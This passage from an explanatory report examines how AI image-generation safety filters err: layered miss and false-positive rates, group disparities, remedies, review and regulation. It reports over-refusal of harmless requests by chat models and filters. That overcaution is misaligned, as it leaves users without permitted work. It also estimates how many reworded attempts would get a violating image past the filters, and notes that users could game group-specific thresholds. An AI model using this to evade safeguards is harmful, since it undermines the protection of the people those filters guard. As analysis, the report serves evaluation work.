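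If the scores were already right, separate thresholds can harm people in both groups. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from diabetes screening, which is worthwhile for patients with a risk above about 1.5%. With that threshold, screening misses 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients with it. Thresholds of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would make both rates 0.7%, but some low-risk white patients would then have unnecessary tests, and some Asian patients who needed a test wouldn't get one. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) raises the same objection about bail, where one defendant could go free while an equally risky defendant of another race stayed in jail.

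Yet Chohlas-Wood and colleagues don't recommend ignoring race. In their example, a model that left out race underestimated the risk for Asian patients. Those with an estimated risk of 1.15% had a real risk close to 2%. This supports using group information to correct the probabilities and then applying one threshold to everyone.

Whether a provider should do this depends on why the scores differ, which error rates can't show. Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations in which the scores, outcomes and groups had exactly the same statistics, although the best score depended directly on group membership in one and only on a relevant characteristic more common in one group in the other. Someone has to look at the images to find out whether a filter scores pictures of women too high or those pictures really are more often borderline.

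Hardt and colleagues' method is also hard to apply in practice because it assumes that each person's group is known, whereas an image filter would have to infer it from the picture. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) examines what happens to the method when this information is unreliable. Suppose the filter identifies the group correctly 80% of the time, and its mistakes about group are unrelated to its other errors. In the example of shifted scores, the false negative rates would be 18.9% and 14.0%, so the gap would shrink from 15 points to about 5. But the false positive rate for the group whose scores were already correct would rise from 6.7% to 8.5%.

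Real guesses may be much less accurate for some groups. The software that Doh and colleagues used recognised only about a third of the Black women in one set of generated images as women. A filter that relied on this software to choose between sex-specific thresholds would usually apply the men's threshold to those women. It is also unclear which threshold should apply to a picture of several people, or to a generated person whose race or sex viewers disagree about. A user who learned that one group had a looser threshold could also try to make the person in an image look like a member of that group.

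Age is a partial exception, because it can change whether an image is allowed. OpenAI already has its age classifier treat doubtful cases as children, and the cost rule supports this when mistaking a child for an adult is much worse than the reverse. Sex and skin tone don't change the harm in the same way, so a provider needs evidence that the scores are wrong to justify thresholds that differ by sex or skin tone.

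## What do several layers of filtering add, and what do they cost?

A second filter catches some of the unsafe images that the first misses, but it also blocks some harmless requests that the first would have allowed. In OpenAI's April 2026 test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, the image check alone would have missed 12.7% of the violating images made in instant mode. With a prompt filter in front of it, the system missed 3.9%. OpenAI gave no matching figure for harmless requests, but in a test of its 2025 system, one extra layer raised the share of harmless requests refused from 5.9% to 14.4%.

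### The layers in a current system

When someone asks ChatGPT to edit an uploaded photograph, the request can fail at four points:

1. The chat model that the user is talking to can decline to start the image tool. OpenAI called this the first line of defence in March 2025. Its 2026 system cards list only the other three layers, though the chat model can presumably still refuse.
2. A prompt filter judges the request. Since ChatGPT Images 2.5, language models have done this by checking it against OpenAI's policies, according to OpenAI.
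3. A monitor examines the uploaded photograph and the text that goes with it.
4. The same monitor examines the finished picture.

Some of these layers contain several classifiers, such as the CSAM and photorealistic-person classifiers that OpenAI ran on uploads in 2025.

### How the errors combine

Any layer can block a request. An unsafe image therefore reaches the user only if every layer misses it, while a harmless request fails if even one layer objects. If the layers make their mistakes independently, with miss rates m and false positive rates f, then

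combined miss rate = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

combined false positive rate = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)

Suppose two filtering layers make errors independently. If their false positive rates are 2% and 3%, together they would block 4.9% of harmless requests (1 − 0.98 × 0.97). If they miss 10% and 20% of unsafe images, together they would miss 2% (0.10 × 0.20).

Independence means that a mistake by one layer tells us nothing about whether the other will make one too. That is rarely exactly true, but for two layers the combined rates must stay within these limits:

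larger of f₁ and f₂ ≤ combined false positive rate ≤ f₁ + f₂

m₁ + m₂ − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) ≤ combined miss rate ≤ smaller of m₁ and m₂

In the example, the false positive rate must be between 3% and 5%, so whether the errors are independent hardly affects it. But the miss rate could be anything from 0% to 10%, and at 10% the second layer catches nothing that the first missed.

If r is the correlation between the two layers' misses, then

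combined miss rate = m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

Even a modest correlation of 0.3 between the layers' misses would raise the combined miss rate from 2% to 5.6%. A provider that multiplies its layers' miss rates together may therefore greatly underestimate the share of unsafe images that get through.

The next table applies these rates to the earlier example of a million images, of which 5,000 are unsafe. It assumes the layers' errors are independent, and includes the opposite policy of blocking an image only when both layers flag it.

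| | Unsafe images shown | Harmless images blocked |
|---|---|---|
| First layer only | 500 | 19,900 |
| Block if either layer objects | 100 | 49,200 |
| Block only if both object | 1,400 | 600 |

Here the second layer stops 400 more unsafe images but also blocks about 29,300 more harmless ones, or about 73 for each unsafe image stopped. The layer is therefore worth adding only if missing an unsafe image is more than 73 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

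### Two layers in ChatGPT Images 2.0

OpenAI measured the overlap between the prompt filter and the image check. For each image that its automated grader judged to violate policy, it recorded whether each filter would have caught it. The counts in the first rows below follow from the published totals.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Violating images | 685 | 464 |
| Both layers caught it | 469 | 173 |
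| Only the image check caught it | 129 | 184 |
| Only the prompt filter caught it | 60 | 49 |
| Neither caught it | 27 | 58 |
| Recall of the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Recall of the prompt filter | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Combined recall | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both, if independent | 2.9% | 12.0% |
| Missed by both, actual | 3.9% | 12.5% |

The two layers' errors were close to independent. If they were fully independent, we would expect about 20 images to get past both layers in instant mode, and 27 did, a difference on the edge of what chance could produce. In thinking mode we would expect 56, and 58 did. This is probably because one layer processes text and the other processes images, so they make mistakes for different reasons.

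In everyday use, the image check runs only on images whose prompts passed the first filter. In instant mode, it caught 83% of the violating images in that group, compared with 89% of violating images whose prompts the filter had flagged. The 83% figure is therefore the better guide to what the image check contributes.

The prompt filter did much worse in thinking mode, where it caught fewer than half of the violating images. That mode turns many hostile requests into safe pictures, so the remaining violations may have come mostly from prompts that didn't look hostile, which would be harder for a text filter to catch.

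Layers may not usually be this independent. OpenAI pooled all types of harm, which could hide a correlation between the filters' errors. For example, the prompt filter might be weak on violence and the image check weak on hate, while both make errors on the same ambiguous pictures within each category. These patterns could cancel out in the total. The prompts were also designed to produce violating images, not necessarily to get past both filters. Someone who keeps adjusting a request until it passes both is searching for cases where the layers fail together.

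### Why 99% "safe output" is not 99% recall

OpenAI also reports a figure called safe output, the share of all generated images that either complied with policy or would have been caught:

safe output = 1 − (share of images that violate policy) × (share of those that both layers miss)

This gives 99.1% for instant mode and 99.2% for thinking mode. Thinking mode scores slightly higher because it generated far fewer violating images, even though its filters missed three times as large a share of them. Without filters, instant mode would have scored 78.0% and thinking mode 93.3%.

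Blocking harmless pictures doesn't lower this score, so a system that blocked everything would get 100%. The grader found nothing wrong with 2,427 of the instant-mode images, but OpenAI doesn't report how many of those the filters would have blocked, so the false positive rate is unknown.

The thinking-mode figures are also less certain than you would expect from the number of images. The first run produced too few violations to measure recall well, so OpenAI ran the same 3,112 prompts again until it had 6,944 images. Images from the same prompt tend to resemble one another, and a few unusual prompts could account for many of the misses.

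For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI changed the format and divided the outcomes of hostile prompts into safe pictures, blocked requests and unsafe pictures shown. These are some of the results for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two new models.

| | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
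| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

For sexual content, safety depended almost entirely on the filters. Of the cases that didn't end in a safe picture, only about 1 in 170 got through the filters, compared with more than 1 in 5 for wrongdoing.

Some of the samples are small. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with a test of 193 prompts in which one unsafe picture got through. ChatGPT Images 2.0 showed an unsafe picture for 1.64% of the same prompts, but the improvement to 1.09% isn't statistically significant. In the April test, 0.9% of that model's instant-mode images were unsafe and got past both layers, so the choice of prompts affects the rate at least as much as the change of model. OpenAI doesn't report the recall of each layer or an over-refusal rate for the new system.

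### What chat refusals cost in 2025

OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o image generator it launched in March 2025 are more informative about harmless requests, because they measured over-refusals as well as unsafe results. OpenAI first tested the generator with only the prompt and output filters, then added the chat model's refusals.

Some of the test conversations came from red-teaming, in which people or software try to make a system misbehave. Others used text prompts that reflected real-world use. The percentages below are calculated from the scores OpenAI published.

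| Test | Layers | Unsafe results | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming by people | Filters only | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| | With chat refusals | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| Automated red-teaming | Filters only | 3.1% | 10.1% |
| | With chat refusals | 2.5% | 17.0% |
| Realistic prompts | Filters only | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| | With chat refusals | 6.8% | 0.7% |

On the conversations written by people, chat refusals removed about 36% of the remaining unsafe results and blocked 9% of the harmless requests that the filters would have allowed. On realistic prompts, they removed about 4% of the unsafe results and blocked 0.3% of the harmless requests. The extra layer seems to have had a large effect on requests near the boundary of the policy but little effect on ordinary use.

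Much of the increase in over-refusals came from requests involving violent, abusive or hateful imagery. In the human red-teaming, over-refusals in this category rose from 8.3% to 20.5%, while unsafe results fell from 8.6% to 4.8%. For erotic content, over-refusals rose only from 8.8% to 11.6%, and unsafe results fell from 2.9% to 2.1%. A provider could reasonably want the chat model to be strict about one of these categories and lenient about the other.

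Oddly, unsafe results were more common on realistic prompts than on hostile ones, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. It also doesn't give the number of requests behind each percentage, so we can't calculate how many harmless requests the chat model refused for each unsafe picture it prevented.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) gives both error rates for a video generator's output filters. The filters caught 99.7% of unsafe self-harm videos but blocked 5.4% of harmless ones in that category. For extremism and hate, they caught 96.8% and blocked 0.9%. Filters for still images may perform differently, but OpenAI evidently can measure false positives, which makes the lack of false-positive rates in the 2026 image cards more noticeable.

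### Over-refusal in other systems

Outside researchers can usually see only whether a request failed, not which layer stopped it. Comparing two versions of the same generator gives some idea of what the layers around it do. Cheng and colleagues tested DALL·E 3 both in ChatGPT and through OpenAI's API, the interface for developers.

| | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
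| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| DALL·E 3 through the API | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% |

DALL·E 3 refused 19 percentage points more of the harmful prompts and 33 points more of the harmless ones in ChatGPT than through the API. The researchers suspect that ChatGPT used the same filters with stricter settings. The chat model's own refusals could also explain some of the difference.

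Stricter filtering isn't always better at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. DALL·E 3 through the API refused more harmful prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro, and fewer harmless ones. Among prompts about illegal activities, DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless ones but only 67% of the harmful ones. It rejected a prompt for a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes, but accepted one for a realistic picture of people planning them.

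All of these systems are now old. The rates for harmless prompts are also a poor guide to ordinary requests, because Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon, often refused.

Image editing adds another layer, a check on the uploaded image. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) paired 660 images, half of them AI-generated, with nine editing instructions. They sent the pairs to older editing models from Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image) and OpenAI (GPT Image 1 Mini), and to Alibaba's Qwen.

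| | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions blocked | 87.1% | 81.6% |
| Neutral edits of unsafe images blocked | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Harmless edits of safe images blocked | 10.9% | 7.0% |
| Harmless edits of everyday photographs blocked | 3.6% | 0.7% |

(The third row comes from the paper's detailed results. The paper compares the everyday photographs with higher figures, 14.0% and 11.5%, which also include requests to blur or tone down unsafe images.)

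Whether the systems blocked an edit depended much more on the instruction than on the uploaded image. When the instruction was harmful, Google's system allowed 13.1% of the edits of safe images and 12.7% of those of unsafe images. The safe images in the third row came from the same categories as the unsafe ones, such as violence, and the systems blocked far more edits of these safe images than of everyday photographs. The systems also blocked about a fifth of the requests to make unsafe images less harmful. Yang and colleagues recorded only whether a system returned an image, so some of the edits it allowed may have been safe.

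Alibaba offers Qwen both as a download and as an online service, and comparing the two versions shows what the layers around a model can add. The downloaded model never refused a request. The online version blocked 61.9% of requests involving unsafe sexual images and about 4% of those involving safe images from the same category. It blocked a far smaller share of requests in other categories.

*SafeEditor* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested individual filters on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5. On images made from Cheng and colleagues' prompts, the false positive rate was 16.75% for the prompt filter LatentGuard and 10.47% for the image filter LLaVAGuard. If their errors were independent, using both would block 25.5% of the harmless images. Replacing LatentGuard with GuardT2I, a prompt filter with a false positive rate of 0.83%, would reduce this to 11.2%. GuardT2I isn't necessarily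 better, since a filter that rarely blocks anything may also miss a lot of harmful content.

Zhang and colleagues judged even the prompt filters by whether the resulting picture was safe. If someone asks for something forbidden but the generator makes a harmless picture, blocking the request counts as a false positive. A provider whose policy forbids the request itself would consider the same block correct. A prompt filter and an image filter can therefore disagree while each is right by its own standard.

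Google and Microsoft publish less about their filters' errors than OpenAI does. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) list safety filtering among the safeguards but give no error rates. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) describes filters for prompts and outputs but reports only that safety was broadly similar to the previous version's.

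Recent systems still refuse some harmless requests. According to *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for designing interactive stories, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. One refusal isn't enough to estimate how often this happens or to tell which layer was responsible.

### Repeated attempts

A filter that stops nearly every unsafe picture can still fail against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has a chance q of producing an unsafe picture that gets through, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

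1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

In the instant-mode test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, q was 27 / 3,112, or 0.87%.

| Attempts | Chance that at least one unsafe picture gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 50 | 35% |
| 100 | 58% |

A user needs about 80 attempts in instant mode, or 83 in thinking mode, to have an even chance of getting at least one violating image past the filters. These numbers are close because thinking mode produces fewer violating images but its filters miss a larger share of them. An even chance that at least one gets through takes only about 17 violating images in instant mode and 5 in thinking mode. A new trick that made thinking mode produce violating images as readily as instant mode could therefore make it the less safe of the two.

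The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose instead that 1% of prompts succeed 87% of the time and the rest never do. The average success rate is still 0.87%, but after 100 attempts with one randomly chosen prompt, the chance of success is only 1%. Resending the same prompt may therefore add little to the user's chance of success. Rewording it after every block creates a new prompt each time, which brings the odds closer to those in the table.

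Testers at Microsoft repeatedly attacked an earlier image generator while its developers fixed the weaknesses the attacks exposed. According to Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026), most of the remaining weaknesses took moderate to high effort to reproduce. This is reassuring about casual misuse, but the finding can't be compared with OpenAI's results without a success rate or a number of attempts. Providers can also limit repeated attempts. OpenAI suspends some accounts when it detects a continuing pattern of biological misuse, so an attacker may not get 80 attempts.

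Harmless users make repeated requests too. If two layers wrongly block 4.9% of harmless requests, someone who makes ten separate edits has a 40% chance of at least one wrongful block. A service that returns four pictures per request and checks each with a 2% false positive rate would withhold at least one picture in about 8% of harmless requests. In practice these errors probably cluster, so most people would rarely see one, while someone whose work is close to the policy's boundary might see them every day.

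### How differences between groups add up

Adding layers affects group differences in false positives differently from group differences in misses. The next table uses invented rates and assumes that, within each group, the layers' errors are independent of one another.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, layer 1 | 3% | 1% | 2 points | 3.0 |
| False positive rate, layer 2 | 6% | 2% | 4 points | 3.0 |
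| **False positive rate, both layers** | 8.8% | 3.0% | 5.8 points | 3.0 |
| Miss rate, each layer | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| **Miss rate, both layers** | 4% | 1% | 3 points | 4.0 |

With two layers, the differences between groups in false positive rates roughly add up, so two small gaps can make a large one. The ratios between their miss rates multiply. A second layer protects both groups much better, but unsafe images of group A go from being twice as likely to get through as those of the other group to four times as likely. The gap in miss rates has then shrunk as a difference but grown as a ratio.

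The biases of different layers can also offset each other. If one layer wrongly blocks more images of women and another wrongly blocks more images of men, the combined rates of wrongly blocked images could be nearly equal for the two groups.

A layer that doesn't process the generated image can also create differences between groups. Cheng and colleagues mention that in 2024, Google's Gemini reportedly refused requests for pictures of white people while accepting similar requests for other groups. According to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*, Google said the model had refused some prompts because it had become more cautious than intended. An audit of the output classifier alone wouldn't have found this problem.

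Several layers may also block the same kind of picture. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, people who sell or photograph swimwear and lingerie complain that Google's image generator blocks ordinary product pictures. Some blame words such as "bikini", others the image filter. This evidence is anecdotal, and nobody in the thread compared women's clothing with men's. But a prompt filter that reacts to "bikini" and an image filter that reacts to bare skin would both mostly affect pictures of women.

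If the two filters block exactly the same pictures, the second adds no wrongful blocks. But fixing only one wouldn't help users whose harmless pictures they block, because the other would still block those pictures. To find such overlaps, a provider would need to run every layer on the same harmless requests, as OpenAI did with violating images, and compare the results by the perceived group of the people shown. OpenAI's 2026 cards break down results by type of harm at most, not by who appears in the picture.

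## What reduces errors and unequal treatment?

The best-supported way to reduce a filter's overall errors is to train it on labelled images similar to those it will check. There is much less evidence on how to treat groups more equally. Researchers who tested the newer classifiers mostly didn't compare errors between groups. OpenAI measured the effects of one remedy separately for women and men, but that remedy corrects a generator's training data rather than a filter's decisions.

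### Training on generated images

Qu and colleagues trained PerspectiveVision, their version of LLaVA, on 80% of the UnsafeBench images and kept the rest for testing. Each training example paired an image with a list of forbidden categories. For some unsafe images, they listed only categories that the image didn't violate and made "safe" the correct answer. This trained the model to judge images against the list instead of flagging anything alarming.

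They also trained two simpler CLIP-based classifiers on the same images. The table compares F1 scores on the remaining UnsafeBench images and on five collections from other sources.

| | UnsafeBench test images | Average of five outside collections | The AI-generated outside collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerspectiveVision | 0.844 | 0.815 | 0.675 |
| CLIP with linear heads | 0.859 | 0.703 | 0.654 |
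| CLIP with soft prompts | 0.687 | 0.802 | 0.500 |
| GPT-4V, no extra training | 0.717 | 0.789 | 0.577 |

(The averages above follow from the five published scores. The paper gives higher averages for three of the four classifiers, including 0.836 for PerspectiveVision and 0.830 for GPT-4V.)

The linear heads did best on images from the same source as their training data and worst on the outside collections, so a provider that tested only on same-source images would have chosen the wrong classifier.

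PerspectiveVision beat GPT-4V on the 800 AI-generated images from outside UnsafeBench, and Qu and colleagues attribute this to the AI-generated images in its training data. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a version on photographs alone. On the UnsafeBench images, some of the gain probably comes from learning the standards of the three people who labelled both the training and test sets.

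A larger project gives clearer evidence that labelled data matters. In *T2ISafety*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 68,000 hand-labelled images, both real and generated, and used them to train a vision-language model called ImageGuard. Ordinary training on these images raised the model's F1 score from 0.551 to 0.840. Changes to the model's design and training method added only another 0.02.

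ImageGuard scored lower on outside images, but still higher than GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model. On the same 800 generated images, ImageGuard scored 0.689 and GPT-4o scored 0.625. On UnsafeBench, ImageGuard scored 0.683 and GPT-4o scored 0.555.

It is unclear whether ImageGuard is better than PerspectiveVision. Li and colleagues list PerspectiveVision's score on the 800 generated images as 0.500, but Qu and colleagues reported that score for CLIP with soft prompts. They reported 0.675 for PerspectiveVision, which is close to ImageGuard's score.

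ImageGuard can also label the apparent sex, age and race of people in an image, which the commercial models in the study refused to do. Li and colleagues used these labels to measure which groups of people image generators tend to depict. Auditors could use them to sort images by group and then compare a filter's errors across groups, provided that people checked a sample from each group.

Labelling is the most laborious part of this approach. OpenAI's 2022 post *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company chose which images to label for the filters that removed sexual and violent images from the generator's training data. OpenAI started with a few hundred examples of each category. To reduce false positives, people labelled images that the current classifier had flagged. To reduce misses, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled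 data, identified the unsafe images that they tended to miss, and searched for similar unlabelled images.

A provider could use the same approach to narrow a gap between groups, for example by labelling harmless images of women that its filter flags. Careful data collection may not be enough, though. OpenAI tried to avoid bias when it built these classifiers, but they still removed a larger share of images captioned "woman" than of images captioned "man".

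### Correcting for a biased filter in training data

OpenAI discovered the problem by training two versions of an earlier generator, one on filtered images and one on unfiltered ones. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more images of men than of women, while the filtered version produced almost only images of men.

The filters examined only images, but OpenAI could compare word counts in the images' captions before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected both that the original data showed women in more sexual contexts and that the classifiers were biased, but the word counts can't show how much each contributed.

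OpenAI gave some of the remaining images more weight in training instead of changing the filters. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cat and dog pictures, and a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. Twice as many cats as dogs remain, so counting each dog picture twice restores the balance.

To do this without choosing categories by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. Each image's weight was

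w = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an 80% chance that an image came from the unfiltered set, the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. This gives more weight to the kinds of images that the filter often removed.

This second classifier has to be fairly crude. If it learned exactly which images the filter removes, it would give every remaining image the same score, and so the same weight. OpenAI used a linear head on a small CLIP model, which could recognise broad types of image but not reproduce the filter's decisions.

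After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were each within about 1% of their original values. The generator's pictures also became more like the unfiltered version's on the prompts where OpenAI had noticed bias. OpenAI acknowledges that word counts are a rough measure. Reweighting also doesn't restore wrongly removed images, and the filters had removed about 5% of the dataset, most of it harmless.

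For DALL·E 3, OpenAI made the filters less selective, which enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women. This reduces false positives but presumably leaves more sexual images in the training data, which makes later safeguards more important.

Reweighting works for training data because only the overall mix matters. If a filter wrongly removes one picture of a woman doctor, another can replace it. An output filter, however, decides whether a particular user gets a particular picture, and giving more weight to other pictures of women doesn't help a user whose picture it blocked. Balancing the blocking rates directly would require different thresholds for different groups, which have their own problems.

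A provider could still weight errors differently when it trains the output classifier, for example by penalizing mistakes on harmless images of women more heavily. OpenAI's study didn't test this.

### Models that apply a written policy

Because general-purpose models often misapply written policies, Song and colleagues trained two small models, called PolicyShiftGuard, to follow them better. They showed each model the same image under two policies, one that forbids it and one that allows it, and used the loss

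L = max(0, m − [s(forbids) − s(allows)])

where s is the model's unsafe score under each policy and m is the minimum gap the researchers wanted. If m is 1 and the two scores are 2.0 and 1.5, the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero only when the scores are at least 1 apart. Without this part of the training, the larger model's F1 score fell from 0.769 to 0.592.

The next table compares it with Gemini 3 Flash and with Qwen3.5-35B, an open model that the researchers ran with and without written reasoning.

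| | Accuracy | Correct on both sides of a policy change | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard (larger model) | 78.1% | 72.1% | 0.16 seconds |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6% | 6.0 seconds |
| Qwen3.5-35B, with reasoning | 67.2% | 29.8% | 13.1 seconds |
| Qwen3.5-35B, without reasoning | 60.2% | 18.6% | 0.12 seconds |

PolicyShiftGuard's lead in accuracy comes from policies similar to those it was trained on. On new types of policy, Gemini was right 78.3% of the time and PolicyShiftGuard 69.9%. A provider that often rewrites its rules might therefore prefer Gemini, if its users can wait six seconds longer.

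Reasoning made Qwen more accurate but about 110 times slower. It didn't help PolicyShiftGuard. When Song and colleagues trained the larger model to write out its reasoning, its F1 score was 12.3 points lower than when it gave only a decision.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found a similar pattern in filters for chatbot responses, some of which involved images. A filter that gave only a label had a higher F1 score than one that reasoned first, and was about 150 times faster. When the reasoning filter produced its label, only about 6% of its attention was on the image, whereas an even spread would have put 47% there. The filter may have been relying mostly on the text it had generated, though attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses. The faster filter flagged too many harmless images.

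In 2025, *SafeVision* described large models as too slow and expensive for filtering at scale, but OpenAI evidently now accepts the cost of using them to check ChatGPT's images.

None of these studies' main results break down errors by perceived group. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) compared vision-language models' answers by gender, race, age and skin tone, but the questions were about personal traits, such as whether someone looked polite. Bias in those answers may or may not extend to judgments about nudity.

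Written policies could help with unequal treatment that comes from the rules themselves. If a provider forbids bare chests only on women, it can change that rule by editing a sentence. But the model might still judge the same swimsuit as more sexual on a woman than on a man.

### Better test images

An audit needs enough images of every group. If a filter's actual false positive rate is 3% for one group and 2% for another, researchers would need about 3,800 harmless images of each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would probably have to collect extra images of less common groups.

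Auditors could also match the images for pose and clothing, which the 2024 audit of photographs didn't do. This may be easier with generated images, because an AI editor can change the person and leave the rest of the image unchanged. Piao and colleagues already use an editor to turn unsafe images into harmless ones. If a filter blocked only the woman in 40 of 1,000 matched pairs and only the man in 10, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference. People would have to check that the editor hadn't also changed the clothing or made one image more suggestive.

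Matched pairs show whether a filter treats similar pictures alike. To measure how often the filter wrongly blocks pictures of women in practice, a provider also needs a random sample of the images its users generate.

Better labels on training data can help explain the gaps that audits find. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to add perceived gender and race labels to a large collection of web images. They found that how often gender occurred with other concepts in the data predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. This result is a correlation and concerns the models' associations, not a filter's errors. But anyone who trains a filter on these images can now use the labels to check whether one group dominates the unsafe examples.

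The main obstacle to testing CSAM classifiers is the lack of legal access to test images, which OpenAI overcame by working with NCMEC. François and colleagues propose a way to open such tests to more developers. NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline for reporting abuse images, would keep a set of verified images on a secure server. Developers would submit their classifiers and receive error rates by type of content and demographic group, without seeing the images. Buyers could also compare products on the same test.

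### Human review and appeal

Checking flagged images by hand corrects false positives but not misses, and it is slow. In the earlier example of a million images, reviewing the 24,400 that were blocked would take about 68 hours at 10 seconds each.

Appeals need less work because reviewers see only the decisions that users contest. Appeals can also show that a filter has become too strict. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* uses Meta as an example of how to check this after a sudden rise in removals. If Meta had started removing more harmless posts, we would expect more users to appeal, or more of the appeals to succeed.

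Either kind of check is probably much rarer for a blocked generated image than for a deleted post. The user hasn't seen the image, so they can't easily argue that it was harmless. Trying again takes seconds, while an appeal could take days. Someone who runs Stable Diffusion on their own computer has nobody to appeal to.

Retrying does little to help people whose subject itself triggers the filter, such as someone who sells swimwear. A provider could let these users report blocks, have staff review a sample of the reports, and then correct the filter for everyone, even if it didn't answer each user.

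Review matters more when a flag affects someone's account. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) says the company combines automated systems with human review to identify harmful material. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a milder response to attempts to find abuse material in ChatGPT. According to Newsroom America, it removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, then restricts the account for longer or closes it after repeated violations. A wrongly flagged user would lose a day's access instead of the whole account.

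Smaller companies may not be able to build a review system themselves. ROOST offers free software called Coop that includes review queues, appeals, and a way to report CSAM to NCMEC.

Reviewers can also introduce differences of their own. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) asked people whether platforms should remove the same written online comments. The estimated chance of wanting a comment removed was 33% for women and 30% for men; it was 39% for Asian participants and 35% for Black participants. White participants wanted fewer comments removed than any of the minority groups did. The differences may not be the same for images, but the choice of reviewers could affect which images get through.

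### Disclosure and the law

Rodriguez and colleagues cite research suggesting that transparency has reduced racial bias in other kinds of image recognition, though publishing error rates by group doesn't correct errors by itself. They also say that companies hesitate to publish these rates for fear of criticism or legal liability. Coop puts some pressure on developers by reserving space for a model card beside every outside tool it offers, even if the developer has left the fields empty.

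Since February 2024, the EU's Digital Services Act has required providers of intermediary services to report on their content moderation at least once a year, including the error rate of automated systems, according to the European Commission. Article 15 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, also requires figures on complaints and on how many decisions the provider reversed. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets common templates for the reports.

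The law doesn't specify how to calculate the error rate. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*, point out that ordinary accuracy is unsuitable when harmful content is rare, and that the Act doesn't specify which test data or correct answers to use. The filter in the example of a million images shows how much room this leaves:

| Possible measure | Result |
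|---|---|
| Share of all decisions that are wrong | 2% |
| Share of harmless images that the filter blocks | 2% |
| Share of unsafe images that it misses | 10% |
| Share of blocks that are wrong | 82% |
| Share of blocks reversed, if 1% of wrongly blocked users appeal and win | 0.8% |

A company could make the same filter look excellent or terrible by choosing which row to report. Zornetta (2026) argues that transparency reports must be reliable and independently verifiable to be meaningful. Even a verified overall figure wouldn't reveal unequal treatment, because Article 15 doesn't require results by sex, skin tone or age.

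Online platforms must give users a reason when they remove or restrict content, and these reasons go into a public database, as *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) describes. A similar duty for generated images could help users who now see only a black square.

It is uncertain whether these duties cover image generators. The DSA applies to services that transmit or store information provided by their users, so it clearly applies when X removes a Grok picture that someone has posted. But if a generator withholds a picture before anyone sees it, the company could argue that its own model, not a user, provided the picture. A regulator might reply that the user provided the prompt and perhaps a photograph. Image generators built into a social network seem more likely to fall under the Act than separate ones.

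British and American laws deal more with harmful images than with filters' mistakes. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms that host users' content to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The UK's Online Safety Act lets the regulator, Ofcom, require transparency reports from certain large services and decide what the reports must contain. Neither Act specifically requires an image generator to publish its filter's false positive rate. Companies therefore face legal risk for some of the images they let through but little for harmless ones they block, which gives them a reason to set low thresholds for blocking.
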